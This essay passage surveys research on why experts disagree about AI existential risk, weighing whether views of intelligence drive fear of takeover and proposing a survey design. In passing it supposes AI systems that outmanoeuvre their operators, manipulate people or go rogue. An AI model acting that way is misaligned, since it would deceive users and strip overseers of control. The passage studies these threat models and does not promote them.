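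In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, and the concerned group were all experts in relevant fields. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

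Part of this gap is about time. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which draws on an interview with one of the institute's researchers, reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. These sceptics seem to accept the concept of a dangerously intelligent machine but doubt that events will move quickly. If they thought the concept was confused, they would have no reason to expect that to change after 2100.

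Evidence from a much larger set of arguments points the same way. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers. They used several language models to divide the guests' arguments into five types of premise: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then compared 9,182 pairs of opposing conclusions by different speakers and judged that 82 per cent really were incompatible.

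The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their claims about causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what existing systems can do, but they disagree about questions such as how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Definitions mattered more when guests discussed AI companions, because they disagreed about what counts as genuine human connection.

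If different ideas of intelligence were the main cause of the dispute about extinction, definitions should have been prominent there too. They were not, which is the best available evidence against Oldenburg and colleagues' thesis, but it is indirect. Speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitional premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. A claim about causes can also depend on a view of intelligence. For example, "a smarter system will outmanoeuvre its operators" assumes that the system and its operators can be ranked by how smart they are. Koçak and colleagues themselves mention differing ideas of intelligence and control among the sources of disagreement.

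### People who do not fit the pattern

Mitchell's views fit Oldenburg and colleagues' thesis, since she rejects the idea of "pure" intelligence and is sceptical about superintelligence. Bostrom's also fit, because he takes the opposite position on both. But some people who share Mitchell's view of intelligence still fear AI, and some who share Bostrom's don't.

Schneider warns about superintelligence despite rejecting the usual picture of progress towards it. Chin and colleagues worry about much weaker systems. One of Field's respondents thought it was a misconception that a rogue AI would cause catastrophe, and pointed instead to slow harms such as growing inequality. Bengio is an awkward case for Oldenburg and colleagues, who cite his 2025 safety report as a warning that larger models could become dangerously intelligent. They also cite a 2024 paper he wrote with Mitchell and others as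 an example of doubt that larger models alone will think like people. These views are consistent, because AI might become dangerous without thinking like a person.

LeCun is an exception of the opposite kind. In Koçak and colleagues' summary, he argues that people will have AI assistants "at least as smart" as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will block it much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He ranks machines by smartness, which Oldenburg and colleagues treat as a sign of realism, but he does so to argue that people will be safe. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that machine intelligence would vastly exceed human intelligence by 2045, and he mostly looked forward to it. The researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that Oldenburg and colleagues list as a realist benchmark, but he is a well-known critic of the idea of an intelligence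 explosion.

Even people who take an intelligence explosion seriously may not worry mainly about AI rebelling against humans. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, after inviting 182. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Their most common concerns were that a few people would gain too much power and that progress would speed up in secret. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. That could reflect different views of intelligence, but it could equally reflect what each group sees at work, or who chooses to work where.

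These exceptions show that a person's view of intelligence doesn't settle what that person fears, though they don't disprove a tendency. The strength of the tendency is unknown because none of these studies measured what their participants took intelligence to be. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) included intelligence in a list of capacities, along with emotions and free will, that AI researchers and members of the public rated. But these ratings don't show whether someone thinks of intelligence as one capacity or many.

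### A survey that would answer the question

A better survey would ask about intelligence before mentioning risk. Since many people have never put their view into words, it could show them two systems with different strengths and ask which is more intelligent, and include "there is no answer" as a choice. It could also ask whether a system that excels at mathematics is probably good at persuasion too, and whether a machine that feels nothing could be highly intelligent. These questions would distinguish between the beliefs that intelligence is a single scale, that abilities rise together, and that an intelligent system must have a humanlike mind. The survey would then ask separately about takeover, gradual loss of control and present harms, so that pluralists who worry about the last two are not counted as unconcerned.

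A survey would also have to ask how fast people expect AI to improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of people who expect fast progress fear loss of control, compared with 20 per cent of those who expect slow progress, whatever they think intelligence is. If 80 of 100 realists expect fast progress but only 40 of 100 pluralists do, then 52 realists and 36 pluralists will be afraid. The survey would find more fear among realists, even though realists and pluralists who agreed about speed would be equally likely to be afraid.

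People's views of intelligence might still affect their fears. Those who think of intelligence as one quantity may find it natural to extend its past growth into the future, in which case their view increases their fear by changing their forecast. Alternatively, working at an AI company might lead people to both the view and the forecast. To help separate these possibilities, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the participants Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale, give the others an unrelated text, and then ask everyone for forecasts and estimates of risk.

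Such a study would need more people than most of the existing ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.2 between a view of intelligence and a fear, researchers would need about 194 respondents. At Field's response rate of roughly 10 per cent, they would need to invite about 1,900 experts. The experiment would probably need many more people, because his reading passages changed so few readers' minds.
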